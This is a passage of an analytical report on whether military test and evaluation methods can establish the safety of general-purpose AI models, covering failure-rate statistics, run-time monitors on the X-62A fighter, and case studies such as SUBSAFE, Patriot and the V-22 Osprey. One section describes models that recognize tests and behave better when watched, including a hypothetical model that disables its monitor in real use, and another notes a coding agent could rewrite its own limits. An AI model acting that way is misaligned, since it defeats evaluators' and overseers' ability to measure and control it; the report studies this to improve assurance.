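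| Commercial service | Only if it is part of a major or designated program | Some monitoring, little testing |
| Model still in training | No | Advice on developmental tests |

A defense ministry training its own frontier model would fall into the last row until it had something for ordinary users to try. Testers looking for unintended goals in the model would want to start much earlier, while developers could still change the training. In the Pentagon, the officials responsible for developmental testing would handle that work. Their web page, USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

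Section 218 would probably apply once the model was ready for users, because the project would be a new software program. The office could then examine the data and warn Congress, but it could not delay a release. It would also answer to the same secretary who owned the model and wanted it in use, and its legal independence protects it much less from a secretary than from a program manager.

### What the office has said about AI

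In late 2024 the office was completing a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. The office's latest annual report reached Congress on March 13, 2026, six weeks after the legal deadline, and deals largely with what testers need. They need more people who understand software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. Cybersecurity testers need to learn how attackers and defenders use AI. The report also recommends realistic simulated ranges for testing autonomous systems.

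According to the report, the office also considers it more important to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration as the Pentagon adopts more AI, often through surveys. Such measurements could help identify problems like that of the officer who has time to check only 48 of 240 target recommendations. A test that gave real officers a full shift's worth of recommendations would probably expose this problem, but a test of the model's accuracy alone would miss it.

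The office also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, and a Senate bill would give it new duties. The office plans to study where staff cuts across the Pentagon's test organizations have left gaps in expertise, including in emerging technology. The 2025 reorganization abolished the office's own directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

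## Can military test methods show that a general-purpose model is safe?

Military testers can measure how often a model fails at one fixed job in known conditions. The same methods cannot show that a general-purpose model is safe, because testers keep the number of tests manageable by using shortcuts that depend on things such a model lacks.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n trials. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers who see no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became implausible. By convention they draw the line at 5 percent:

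(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would complete n tests without a failure less than 5 percent of the time.

Testers therefore need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the threshold for the safety standard's Improbable level. If exactly one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 million trials.

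The table applies this to the army headquarters' language model, assuming that the model runs around the clock and makes 240 recommendations per eight-hour shift, and that each check takes ten minutes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days | 500 hours |
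| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 weeks | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 11 years | 500,000 hours |

If 1.7 million GenAI.mil users each asked one question a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean about 600 failures a year.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to measure the reliability of software such as aircraft flight controls by testing it. The paper considers a requirement of no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

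Engineers had hoped to get around this by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers also hoped to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. The same doubt applies to using one language model to check another, because developers train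 them on much of the same text, so they probably fail in some of the same cases.

The argument about test time is weaker for a language model than for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month meets the same requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. A language model is closer to that case. A thousand copies that each answer in ten seconds would finish three million trials in under nine hours.

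Judging the answers takes the most time. Software can score them, but if it misses half of the failures, the true bound doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they don't affect one another and that the failure rate stays the same. For a general-purpose model, meeting these assumptions is harder than running the three million trials.

### The testers' shortcuts

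An operational profile lists the situations a system will face and how often each will occur. Testers draw their trials in the same proportions, so most of their effort goes to common situations. The headquarters might find that 999 of every 1,000 recommendations concern enemy positions far from anyone else and one concerns a village with friendly troops in it.

That profile gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate but a poor estimate of the rate in village cases. Three million trials would include only 3,000 village cases, so even if none failed, the true failure rate in village cases could still be one in 1,000. Testers can deliberately run more village cases, but only if they know beforehand that villages matter.

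Nobody can list every job a general-purpose model might be used for. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI notes that people often use generative models for purposes quite different from those they were trained for. ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised even its developers. Testers therefore have to find out both which jobs a model can do reliably and how well it does a given job.

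Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, only partly fill the gap. ExecutiveGov describes a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication that distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and even the wider figure covers only questions similar to those on the benchmark.

Many questions also have no agreed answer. When engineers release nerve agent in a chamber, they know the detector should sound. But when a model is asked to compare two plans for crossing a river, experienced officers may disagree about which is better. Scoring something easier, such as whether the model cites the right field manual, may not help much. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organization, cautions that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations.

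Designed experiments save trials by varying several factors at once. Suppose testers want to know how light, weather and movement affect a drone's ability to spot trucks. Testing every combination takes eight runs, but four are enough to pair each condition with every condition of the other two factors:

| Run | Light | Weather | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Parked |
| 2 | Day | Fog | Moving |
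| 3 | Night | Clear | Moving |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Parked |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two conditions each have 1,024 combinations, yet 12 runs can estimate each factor's separate effect if the factors do not interact. But the four runs above would miss a drone failure that occurs only when a truck is moving through fog at night.

Testers accept that risk because physical systems mostly change smoothly. If a radio works at 10 and 20 kilometers, it will usually work at 15. Engineers also know where to expect sudden changes, such as near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, no comparable theory exists for machine learning. A tiny change in input can change the output sharply, and bad results can occur throughout the range of conditions, not just at its edges. Designed experiments therefore tend to make learned systems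 look more predictable than they are.

The guidebook recommends adding a search for failures, in which each result determines the next test. If a model makes a small mistake when a report contains two similar village names, testers try three names, then misspelled ones. This is better for finding the worst behavior, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the 3/n bound applies to trials drawn at random from real use. A thousand searches that find no failures may show only that the testers looked in the wrong places.

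Simulation lets testers run trials that would be too dangerous or expensive to run live. They then check a sample of the results against live tests. During early flights of an AI-controlled fighter, the program manager reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023). Testers can use each comparison to improve an aircraft simulator, because the same laws of physics govern the next flight. They have no comparable laws for predicting how colleagues and enemies will respond to a language model's advice, or what rumors will follow from it. They also can't check a simulation of a future war against real results until that war happens.

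Testing can continue after fielding, which would give testers far more evidence than any laboratory could, and from real use. At one question per user a day, GenAI.mil would produce three million trials in less than two days. But people would check few of the answers, and some failures stay hidden. A user notices when a model invents a regulation, but may not notice a security flaw in a program the model wrote. Waiting for failures in the field also makes sense only when the users can survive them.

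Frequent new versions weaken all of this evidence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expected companies to release models with comparable capabilities every month or two, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Pentagon leaders want to deploy new models within 30 days of release. Strictly, the number of trials, n, returns to zero whenever the weights change. Testers can still use the old version's results to decide where to look for problems, but they can't add its clean trials to the new version's without assuming that the two behave alike.

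### Opponents, and models that recognize a test

A valve that sticks at one temperature fails only when that temperature happens to occur, but an enemy will search for wording that makes a model fail. A failure might occur in one of every billion ordinary requests, too rarely for random testing to find. An attacker who finds the right wording can use it every time, and the failure rate for that attacker's requests may be close to 100 percent. A bound based on ordinary use would still be correct for ordinary use, but it would not limit the failure rate under attack.

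NIST acknowledged in 2025 that attacks on AI outnumber and overpower the available defenses, as Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Testers can hire people to attack a model, a practice called red-teaming, and fix the weaknesses they find. This makes the model harder to attack, but nobody can calculate how many attacks remain undiscovered.

Unlike a relief valve, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Safety researchers found in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, and some models mentioned the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they recognized a test, and misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal signals of that recognition. Findings in 2026 were similar. These results undermine the assumption that a model's behavior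 in tests predicts its behavior in use. They do not show that every such model is hiding something, since a model might simply treat an obviously artificial situation as fiction.

Suppose a model would disable its monitor in one of every 1,000 real tasks that gave it the chance, but recognized every test and behaved well in it. Three million tests without a failure would suggest a rate below one in a million, which is at least a thousand times too low. If the model failed to recognize one test in 100, testers would see about 30 failures. They would know there was a problem but would still underestimate its frequency a hundredfold.

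Running more trials doesn't correct this error. Keeping the test questions secret stops a model from memorizing the answers but not from noticing that a situation looks staged. Tests built from recorded real requests should be harder to recognize, and so should quiet monitoring of ordinary use. But testers learn little from either method about rare, high-stakes situations, such as an order to shut the model down during a war, because there are few real examples to copy.

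### A fighter flown by learned software

The military's most impressive success with learned software came from an aircraft whose safety did not depend on testing that software exhaustively. The aircraft, the X-62A, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had long used to imitate other aircraft. In 2022, engineers gave it a computer that could run AI agents from different developers. Such agents learned to dogfight in the Air Combat Evolution program, run with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

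The program flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing. The agents began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements with a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

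An older and much simpler system kept the aircraft safe. The Air Current describes it as a set of "safety trips" that the Air Force had proven in the late 1990s and that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot, who can also disconnect the AI at any time. The AI ran on separate computers from the ordinary flight controls, so a fault in an agent could not disable the means of recovery.

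This arrangement meant that engineers had to prove much less about the AI itself. They could revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness problems, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

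The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even 21 flights without any trouble would rule out only a failure rate above about one in seven per flight. Kohler also doesn't say how often the automatic limits took over. The case for the aircraft's safety rests mostly on decades of experience with the trips and very little on the agents' record.

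Newer limiters intervene more gently. The designers of one called Guardrails, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that it needs three things:

1. A mathematical model of how the aircraft responds to commands.
2. A function that gives a number for each state of the aircraft, positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For a minimum altitude, this could be the height above the floor.
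3. A backup maneuver, such as returning to level flight.

The system repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup maneuver now. If the aircraft could recover with plenty of room, the system passes the pilot's commands through unchanged. As that room shrinks, the system mixes in more of the backup maneuver, which at the limit can replace the pilot's commands completely.

In September 2024, a human pilot flying the X-62A deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The guardrails enforcing those limits passed all 14 tests over five flights, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute these overshoots to their simplified model of the aircraft's controls. The guardrails' mathematical guarantee applies to the real aircraft only as far as the model matches it.

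Neither limiter evaluates whom the AI is fighting. An agent could respect every limit on altitude and speed while attacking a friendly aircraft.

### A limit for code or advice

The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this approach run-time assurance. A monitor watches a capable but unreliable model and switches to a dependable alternative when necessary. Testers must show that the monitor recognizes trouble in time, that the switch works and that the alternative can do the job. For models that write code or advise commanders, the arrangement might look like this:

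| | AI that flies a fighter | Model that writes code | Model that advises commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a monitor can measure | Altitude, speed, g-force, position | Files opened, network connections, commands run | Distance from a proposed target to friendly units or protected sites |
| Possible limit | Minimum altitude | No access beyond an isolated computer | No strike within a kilometer of friendly units |
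| Backup | Level flight, then a human pilot | Stop and restore the last working version | Discard the advice and have staff do the analysis |
| What could still get through | An attack on the wrong aircraft | A hidden flaw in approved code | A persuasive plan based on a false assumption |

The coding model's case is fairly similar to the aircraft's. An isolated computer can block forbidden actions regardless of why the model attempts them, so it also helps if the model has unintended goals. But the monitor must be out of the model's reach. The pilot who attacked Guardrails could only move the aircraft's controls, while a coding agent with an administrator's password might rewrite its own limits. Restoring an old version also can't undo every harm, since it can bring back a deleted file but not reverse the leak of a secret.

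Limits on a model's actions don't show that the code it writes is good. The best equivalent of a safety trip would be a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification. A small, trusted program can check such a proof and reject any code that lacks a valid one, even if the model that wrote the code is unreliable. The guidebook recommends formal methods as a supplement to ordinary testing. They work well for a requirement such as "never open this valve above this pressure", but much less well for a program whose users can't say exactly what it should do.

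Advice to a commander has no measurement equivalent to an aircraft's altitude. A monitor can measure a proposed target's distance from friendly troops if it has accurate positions from an independent source, but it cannot reliably measure how close a campaign plan is to disaster. Researchers have not developed good substitutes either. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that models advising on strategy lack benchmarks suited to military decisions.

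People therefore usually serve as both the monitor for advice and the backup. The guidebook tells testers to check for fatigue, slow responses and lapses of attention when humans are the backup. They should also check that headquarters staff can still do the analysis without the model, because staff who stop practicing may lose that ability.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a defense information center. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Pentagon's operational test office, took effect in December 2024 and contains several good rules for learned systems. Testers must keep realistic test data, including unusual and erroneous inputs, that the developers never see. They must evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do and notice when it goes wrong. After a system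 is fielded, they must support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version.

But the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. The office planned to extend the manual to these kinds of AI when methods for testing them matured. As issued, the manual has no required procedures for the models on GenAI.mil, though it does have them for a program that recognizes tanks in photographs.

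The February 2025 guidebook describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy" and leaves fuller treatment to a later edition. A companion guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) covers autonomous systems. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) also publishes self-assessment questions, such as whether a team has tools for continuous monitoring, but a team can answer yes without showing that the tools detect problems.

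A National Academies study for the Air Force found in 2023 that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The study focused mostly on systems with narrower uses than today's language models, so its findings now serve more as a starting point than as a guide for testing those models.

In March 2026, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that could run the same government tests on any AI system, according to DefenseScoop (2026). They wanted to assess new models continuously as companies released them (Military Times, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, 2026). A shared harness would make comparisons between models faster and fairer. Evaluators would still have to decide which questions represent military use, and a standard set of tests might become easier for models to recognize.

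Two months later, the Pentagon was comparing possible replacements for Anthropic's models with the help of "power users" in five regional commands, The Star reported. Trials by people doing real work are valuable, but the law defines operational testing in terms of typical military users, and power users may be better than most at spotting a model's mistakes.

The volume of work is also large. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. That October audit also found workforce and coordination problems in the oversight of responsible AI. Congress has ordered a department-wide framework for assessing models, but it is not due until June 2027, according to Courtney.

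Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, published a proposal through the Naval Postgraduate School in April 2026 to match the amount of testing to the risk. He writes that permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months, and that one service need not accept another's test results. His plan would create a joint board and three routes to approval:

| Use of the AI | Review |
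|---|---|
| Office chatbots, summaries and administrative work | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| Intelligence aids, logistics and maintenance predictions | Up to 15 days, building on another service's approval |
| Targeting, autonomous weapons and combat systems | Full case for safety and performance under the 2024 manual |

Each model would come with an "AI bill of materials", a file recording its training data, components, test results and legal restrictions. Courtney would also require red-teaming before approval. The 2024 manual already calls for some attacks on AI in tests of whether a system can survive combat, but he wants to make them a compulsory part of testing the model itself.

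The shared records would save work, and 72 hours is enough time to run millions of automated trials. The sorting is the weak point, because an officer could ask a chatbot approved for office work to choose a target. If the Pentagon instead put the chatbot through the full review, its testers would use a manual that excludes generative AI from its scope.

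## How has the discipline performed on real systems?

The military safety discipline has almost no record with general-purpose AI models, but it has a long one with submarines, missiles and aircraft. Official investigators have examined four cases in unusual detail. Safety engineers often cite one of them, the US Navy's submarine program, as a success. In the other three, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, V-22 Ospreys crashed because of defects that program managers already knew about, and a British Nimrod caught fire after an official assessment had missed the danger.

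Four famous cases can show how the discipline works and how it fails, but measuring how often it succeeds would take a random sample of programs, including the many in which nothing went wrong.

### Submarines: strict rules for a few parts

The submarine USS *Thresher* left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for sea trials on April 9, 1963, accompanied by a rescue ship (Houston, 2020, *USS Thresher*). It sank the next day during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a seawater pipe had most probably failed and flooded the engine room (Eccles, 2008, *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher*). The reactor shut down, and when the crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, ice probably blocked the air lines. Some analysts think an electrical fault came before any flooding.

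The Navy sent *Thresher* to sea even though the shipyard had tested 145 of its brazed pipe joints with ultrasound before the trials and found about 14 percent of them substandard. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints, so if the sample was typical, about 400 were substandard.

After the loss, the Navy limited how deep all its submarines could go. On December 20, 1963, it set up the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE).

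SUBSAFE has a deliberately narrow scope. *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) gives its purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover from flooding. Engineers draw a boundary around the structures, pipes, valves and controls that affect either one. Torpedoes, navigation and ordinary workplace injuries fall outside it. In January 2005, USS *San Francisco* ran into an undersea mountain near Guam at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the submarine got back to port. No SUBSAFE rule would have prevented the navigation error, but the program probably contributed a lot to the survival of the rest of the crew.

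Inside the boundary, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. For a seawater valve, this might include records of the alloy's chemistry, each weld's inspection and a pressure test. If a required record is missing, the Navy won't certify the valve, even if it looks sound. An engineer's opinion that a failure is improbable doesn't count as evidence, as it can in the risk matrix.

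A submarine must also stay certified after repairs. If a mechanic opens a certified pipe, the yard must document the work and show again that the pipe meets its requirements. Since 1969, crews have had to complete periodic inspections to keep permission to dive to full depth.

Three groups share control of the program. A program manager runs the budget and schedule, a technical authority sets the engineering requirements, and a safety and quality office audits the work. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that his engineering office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. The program manager can choose among designs that the engineers consider acceptable, but can't drop a requirement to save time. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, a program manager can accept a Medium risk alone, even one that could kill someone.

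Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine, according to NAVSEA, the command that runs the program.

The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat more effective than it was. At least five of the earlier losses were collisions, which better pipes and valves would not have prevented, and the older fleet included many diesel boats that crews operated hard in wartime. But at the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now. Better ships and crews might explain part of that difference, though SUBSAFE very likely explains some of it too.

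The evidence also depends on people recording it honestly. Between 1985 and 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. Federal prosecutors counted more than 240 affected batches, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy. No submarine was lost as a result, but audits missed the fraud for three decades.

SUBSAFE was developed around metal parts, and the Navy certifies the computerized steering and diving controls of its newer submarines under a separate set of requirements. A team training an AI model could keep records as complete as a shipyard's, covering who trained it, on what data and with what test results. But the team would still have no measurement of the model's judgment as informative as a pressure test is for a valve.

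### Patriot: an automatic weapon in a crowded sky

Patriot is an Army system that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It was used to stop ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it did that well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

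Patriot batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On March 23, a battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as one of these missiles and shot it down, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking it. Fox News reports that the battery was tracking the fighter by mistake.

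The Army was supposed to assess Patriot's hazards under the safety standard, and the law called for testing in realistic combat conditions. Directive 3000.09 did not exist yet, but Patriot would probably be exempt from the directive's senior review even now, because the exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden attacks.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio signal, which they should answer automatically. It "performed very poorly", and the board noted that it had also done so in many training exercises, which had exposed the problem years earlier. The board was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

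The second shortfall was that Patriot batteries were poorly connected to other units. A battery's closest link was to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that was weak. Commanders nonetheless tended to assume that the batteries, radar planes and Navy ships were sharing what they detected. A crew that doubted a classification often had no one to check it with.

The third was that Patriot was set up for a heavier missile attack than it faced. It operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That makes sense when a crew has too little time to examine each track. But the 30 days of fighting involved nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1.

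The system shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, so it got nearly every flight right. But if those two aircraft and the nine missiles were its only targets, 18 percent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. When real targets are scarce, a large share of a classifier's alarms can be false even if it is rarely wrong overall.

A failure this rare is also hard to find in testing. To rule out a rate of one in 20,500, testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a shootdown, by the same 3/n rule that applies to language models. The rate per radar observation was even lower, because each flight might pass several of the roughly 60 Patriot units, and the board put the number of possible observations in the millions. Test ranges don't have that much traffic. In a later round of operational tests, the Army had only one flight simulator, so testers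 could examine only one battery at a time, though simulating a crowded sky for a whole battalion would have been more useful.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found more specific faults. The software's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. Crews' training had focused more on recognizing generic threats than on false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed too, so the aircraft could not answer the battery's signal.

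The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. SpaceNews summarized the finding as too much autonomy for the weapon. That is fair, but more authority alone would have done little for the crew, because their only information was the computer's own label. The officer who approves 240 target recommendations has the same problem. The X-62A fighter stayed safe because separate, well-proven software could override the AI. Patriot's identification equipment should have provided a similar independent check, but it worked worse than any other part of the system.

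### V-22 Osprey: known risks that stayed open

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like a plane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy use it, and a joint program office manages it. Four crashes between March 2022 and November 2023, in Norway, California, Australia and off Japan, killed 20 service members (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025). On December 12, 2025, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys the Navy's aircraft, and the Government Accountability Office each published a review of the Osprey.

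Osprey engineers write a formal risk assessment for each hazard and rate it on the risk matrix. According to Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress, the assessments the program had identified since 2010 stood as follows in June 2025:

| Status | Assessments |
|---|---|
| Closed | 45 |
| Open, without a full analysis or response | 19 |
| Monitored for trends before a decision | 15 |
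| Total | 79 |

Six of the monitored risks, such as bird strikes, apply to military aircraft in general, and the program had accepted them for the life of the aircraft. The other 28 unresolved risks had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for 6 to 14 years, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025).

NAVAIR also counted 28 unresolved risks, but its list appears to differ from GAO's. All 28 could be catastrophic, and The Air Current reports that 12 were rated Serious. GAO's list had only eight Serious risks, with a median age of 10 years, according to Air Force Times (2025). NAVAIR similarly found that the Osprey's catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for more than 10 years on average, compared with six years for the Navy's other aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years*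 (2025).

#### Who accepted the gear risk

The November 2023 Osprey crash off Japan shows the possible consequences of an open assessment. The Osprey's gearboxes use a steel alloy that can contain inclusions, tiny foreign particles that weaken a gear. NAVAIR counted 22 cases since 2006 in which inclusions had cracked gears. Investigators suspect that an inclusion also cracked the gear that failed in the Japan crash, though damage from the crash hid the evidence.

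According to The Air Current, the manufacturer's engineers assessed the danger in 2014 and 2020 and rated it potentially catastrophic, with a Remote probability. That combination makes it a Serious risk, which can be accepted only with the users' agreement. The program's safety chief told an Air Force investigator that nobody had completed those acceptances with the Air Force and that "those risks were not processed."

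The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) reports that the program office formally accepted the overall inclusion risk in March 2024, four months after eight people died. The public accounts identify the office but not the official who signed. Crews had therefore flown for about a decade with a Serious risk that nobody had properly accepted, even though the standard's central safeguard is to have a named person answer for each remaining danger.

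#### A calculation the pilots never saw

The ratings also depended on guesses. The engineers started with how often inclusions had cracked gears, then estimated how often a crack would destroy the aircraft before the crew could land. In 2014 they assumed that half the failures would give a detectable warning and end in a safe landing. Depending on such assumptions, the estimated rate ranged from one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours to more than one in a million, enough to change the rating from Improbable to Remote.

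Time over water also affected the estimated risk, because a crew there may have nowhere to land. In 2020 the engineers assumed the Navy's version would spend 80 percent of its flying time over open water, which gave a rate of nearly eight catastrophes per million hours. A 2022 assessment of a related defect used 40 percent for the Navy, lowered the Air Force's figure too, and rated the overall risk as Medium.

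All these figures were based on the assumption that pilots would land promptly when a detector found metal chips in the gearbox oil. But the program office did not share the assessments widely, and the flight manual gave pilots a lot of discretion. The crew off Japan received five chip warnings and then a more urgent caution. The pilot kept watching for other symptoms, such as a change in oil temperature, before treating the problem as an emergency.

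Shortly before the crash, the crew received a message that the chip detector had failed. The pilot was relieved, because a faulty detector would explain the earlier warnings. But the detector had stopped working because so much metal had collected on it. Another system had begun recording abnormal vibrations five minutes before the first warning, but only technicians on the ground could read its data. The gearbox failed 49 minutes after the first warning.

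The U.S. Air Force's *CV-22 accident investigation report released* names both the gearbox failure and the crew's decisions as causes, and lists inadequate risk management as a contributing factor. The pilot could certainly have landed earlier, but no one had told the pilot that the engineers were counting on a quick landing to keep the risk down. Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control fits this crash well.

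#### Adding up the risks

NAVAIR found no standard for how much total risk an aircraft may accumulate. Each of the 12 Serious risks it counted could be expected to cause at least one catastrophe per million flight hours, for a total of at least 12. The fleet has flown about 840,000 hours, so if those rates had applied throughout, it would have had about 10 catastrophes from these risks. NAVAIR counted three. Probably some ratings were too pessimistic, or interim fixes worked better than the engineers expected. Even so, a dozen risks that each look tolerable on the matrix can add up to more risk than most people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

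The assessments left out other dangers. GAO found that squadrons had named overworked maintenance staff and inexperienced aircrews among their top safety concerns. The program office ruled these out of scope because the services, not the program, control staffing and training. In early 2024, a check of aircraft logbooks found more than 40 safety-critical parts in use beyond their life limits.

SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) objects that GAO does not separate design defects from poor training, maintenance and judgment, and that many recent accidents involved the kind of operator error seen in all helicopters. GAO's figures partly support this, since 138 of 242 reported causes of serious accidents were human error in operating the aircraft. But NAVAIR's findings on the worst recent accidents implicate the aircraft more. Seven of the 12 involved failed parts, and in five a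 risk already in the Navy's database led to a catastrophe, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025).

#### After the reviews

Outside reviewers examined the Osprey in 2001, 2009 and 2017. According to NAVAIR, those reviews led to little because they included no way to track whether anyone carried out the recommendations.

The response has been stronger this time. Dougherty and Walsh (2026), in *V-22 Program Update*, told Congress in February that 24 of NAVAIR's 32 recommendations were closed and that gearboxes with cleaner steel had begun reaching the fleet. They also reported that the program had eliminated 29 safety risks over 20 years, so the process sometimes works as intended. The cleaner steel should cut the inclusion risk by 85 percent, but a 2024 assessment found that the remaining risk would still be Serious.

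The Navy has also limited the service life of a part linked to the California crash, in which a slipping clutch suddenly re-engaged. Dougherty and Walsh count more than 127,000 flight hours since then without another such incident. By the 3/n rule, this rules out only a rate above about one incident per 42,000 hours. A redesigned part won't be in the whole fleet until 2034. Meanwhile, NAVAIR (2025) considers the aircraft airworthy "under established controls". GAO still listed all five of its recommendations as open in July 2026.

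Even the basic accident figures have needed correcting. In December 2026, the US military told Japan that it had understated the rate of the most serious accidents for the Air Force's version of the Osprey. The rate between October 1999 and September 2023 was 8.18 per 100,000 flight hours, not 6.23, according to *U.S. Notifies Japan of Error in CV-22 Osprey Accident Rate* (2026). The earlier figure was an average of yearly rates that counted years in which the aircraft did not fly as years without accidents. The corrected rate still excludes the crash off Japan, which happened two months after the period ended.

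### Nimrod: a safety case as paperwork

Britain requires a safety case for its military aircraft, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and environment. Jin and Kapusta propose a framework for military AI that follows a similar idea. A safety case ought to be more demanding than a matrix of ratings, because its writers have to explain why the system is safe.

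On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in flight. The crew headed for Kandahar, but the aircraft broke up before reaching it, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. The review concluded that fuel had escaped through an overflow or a leak and had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct.

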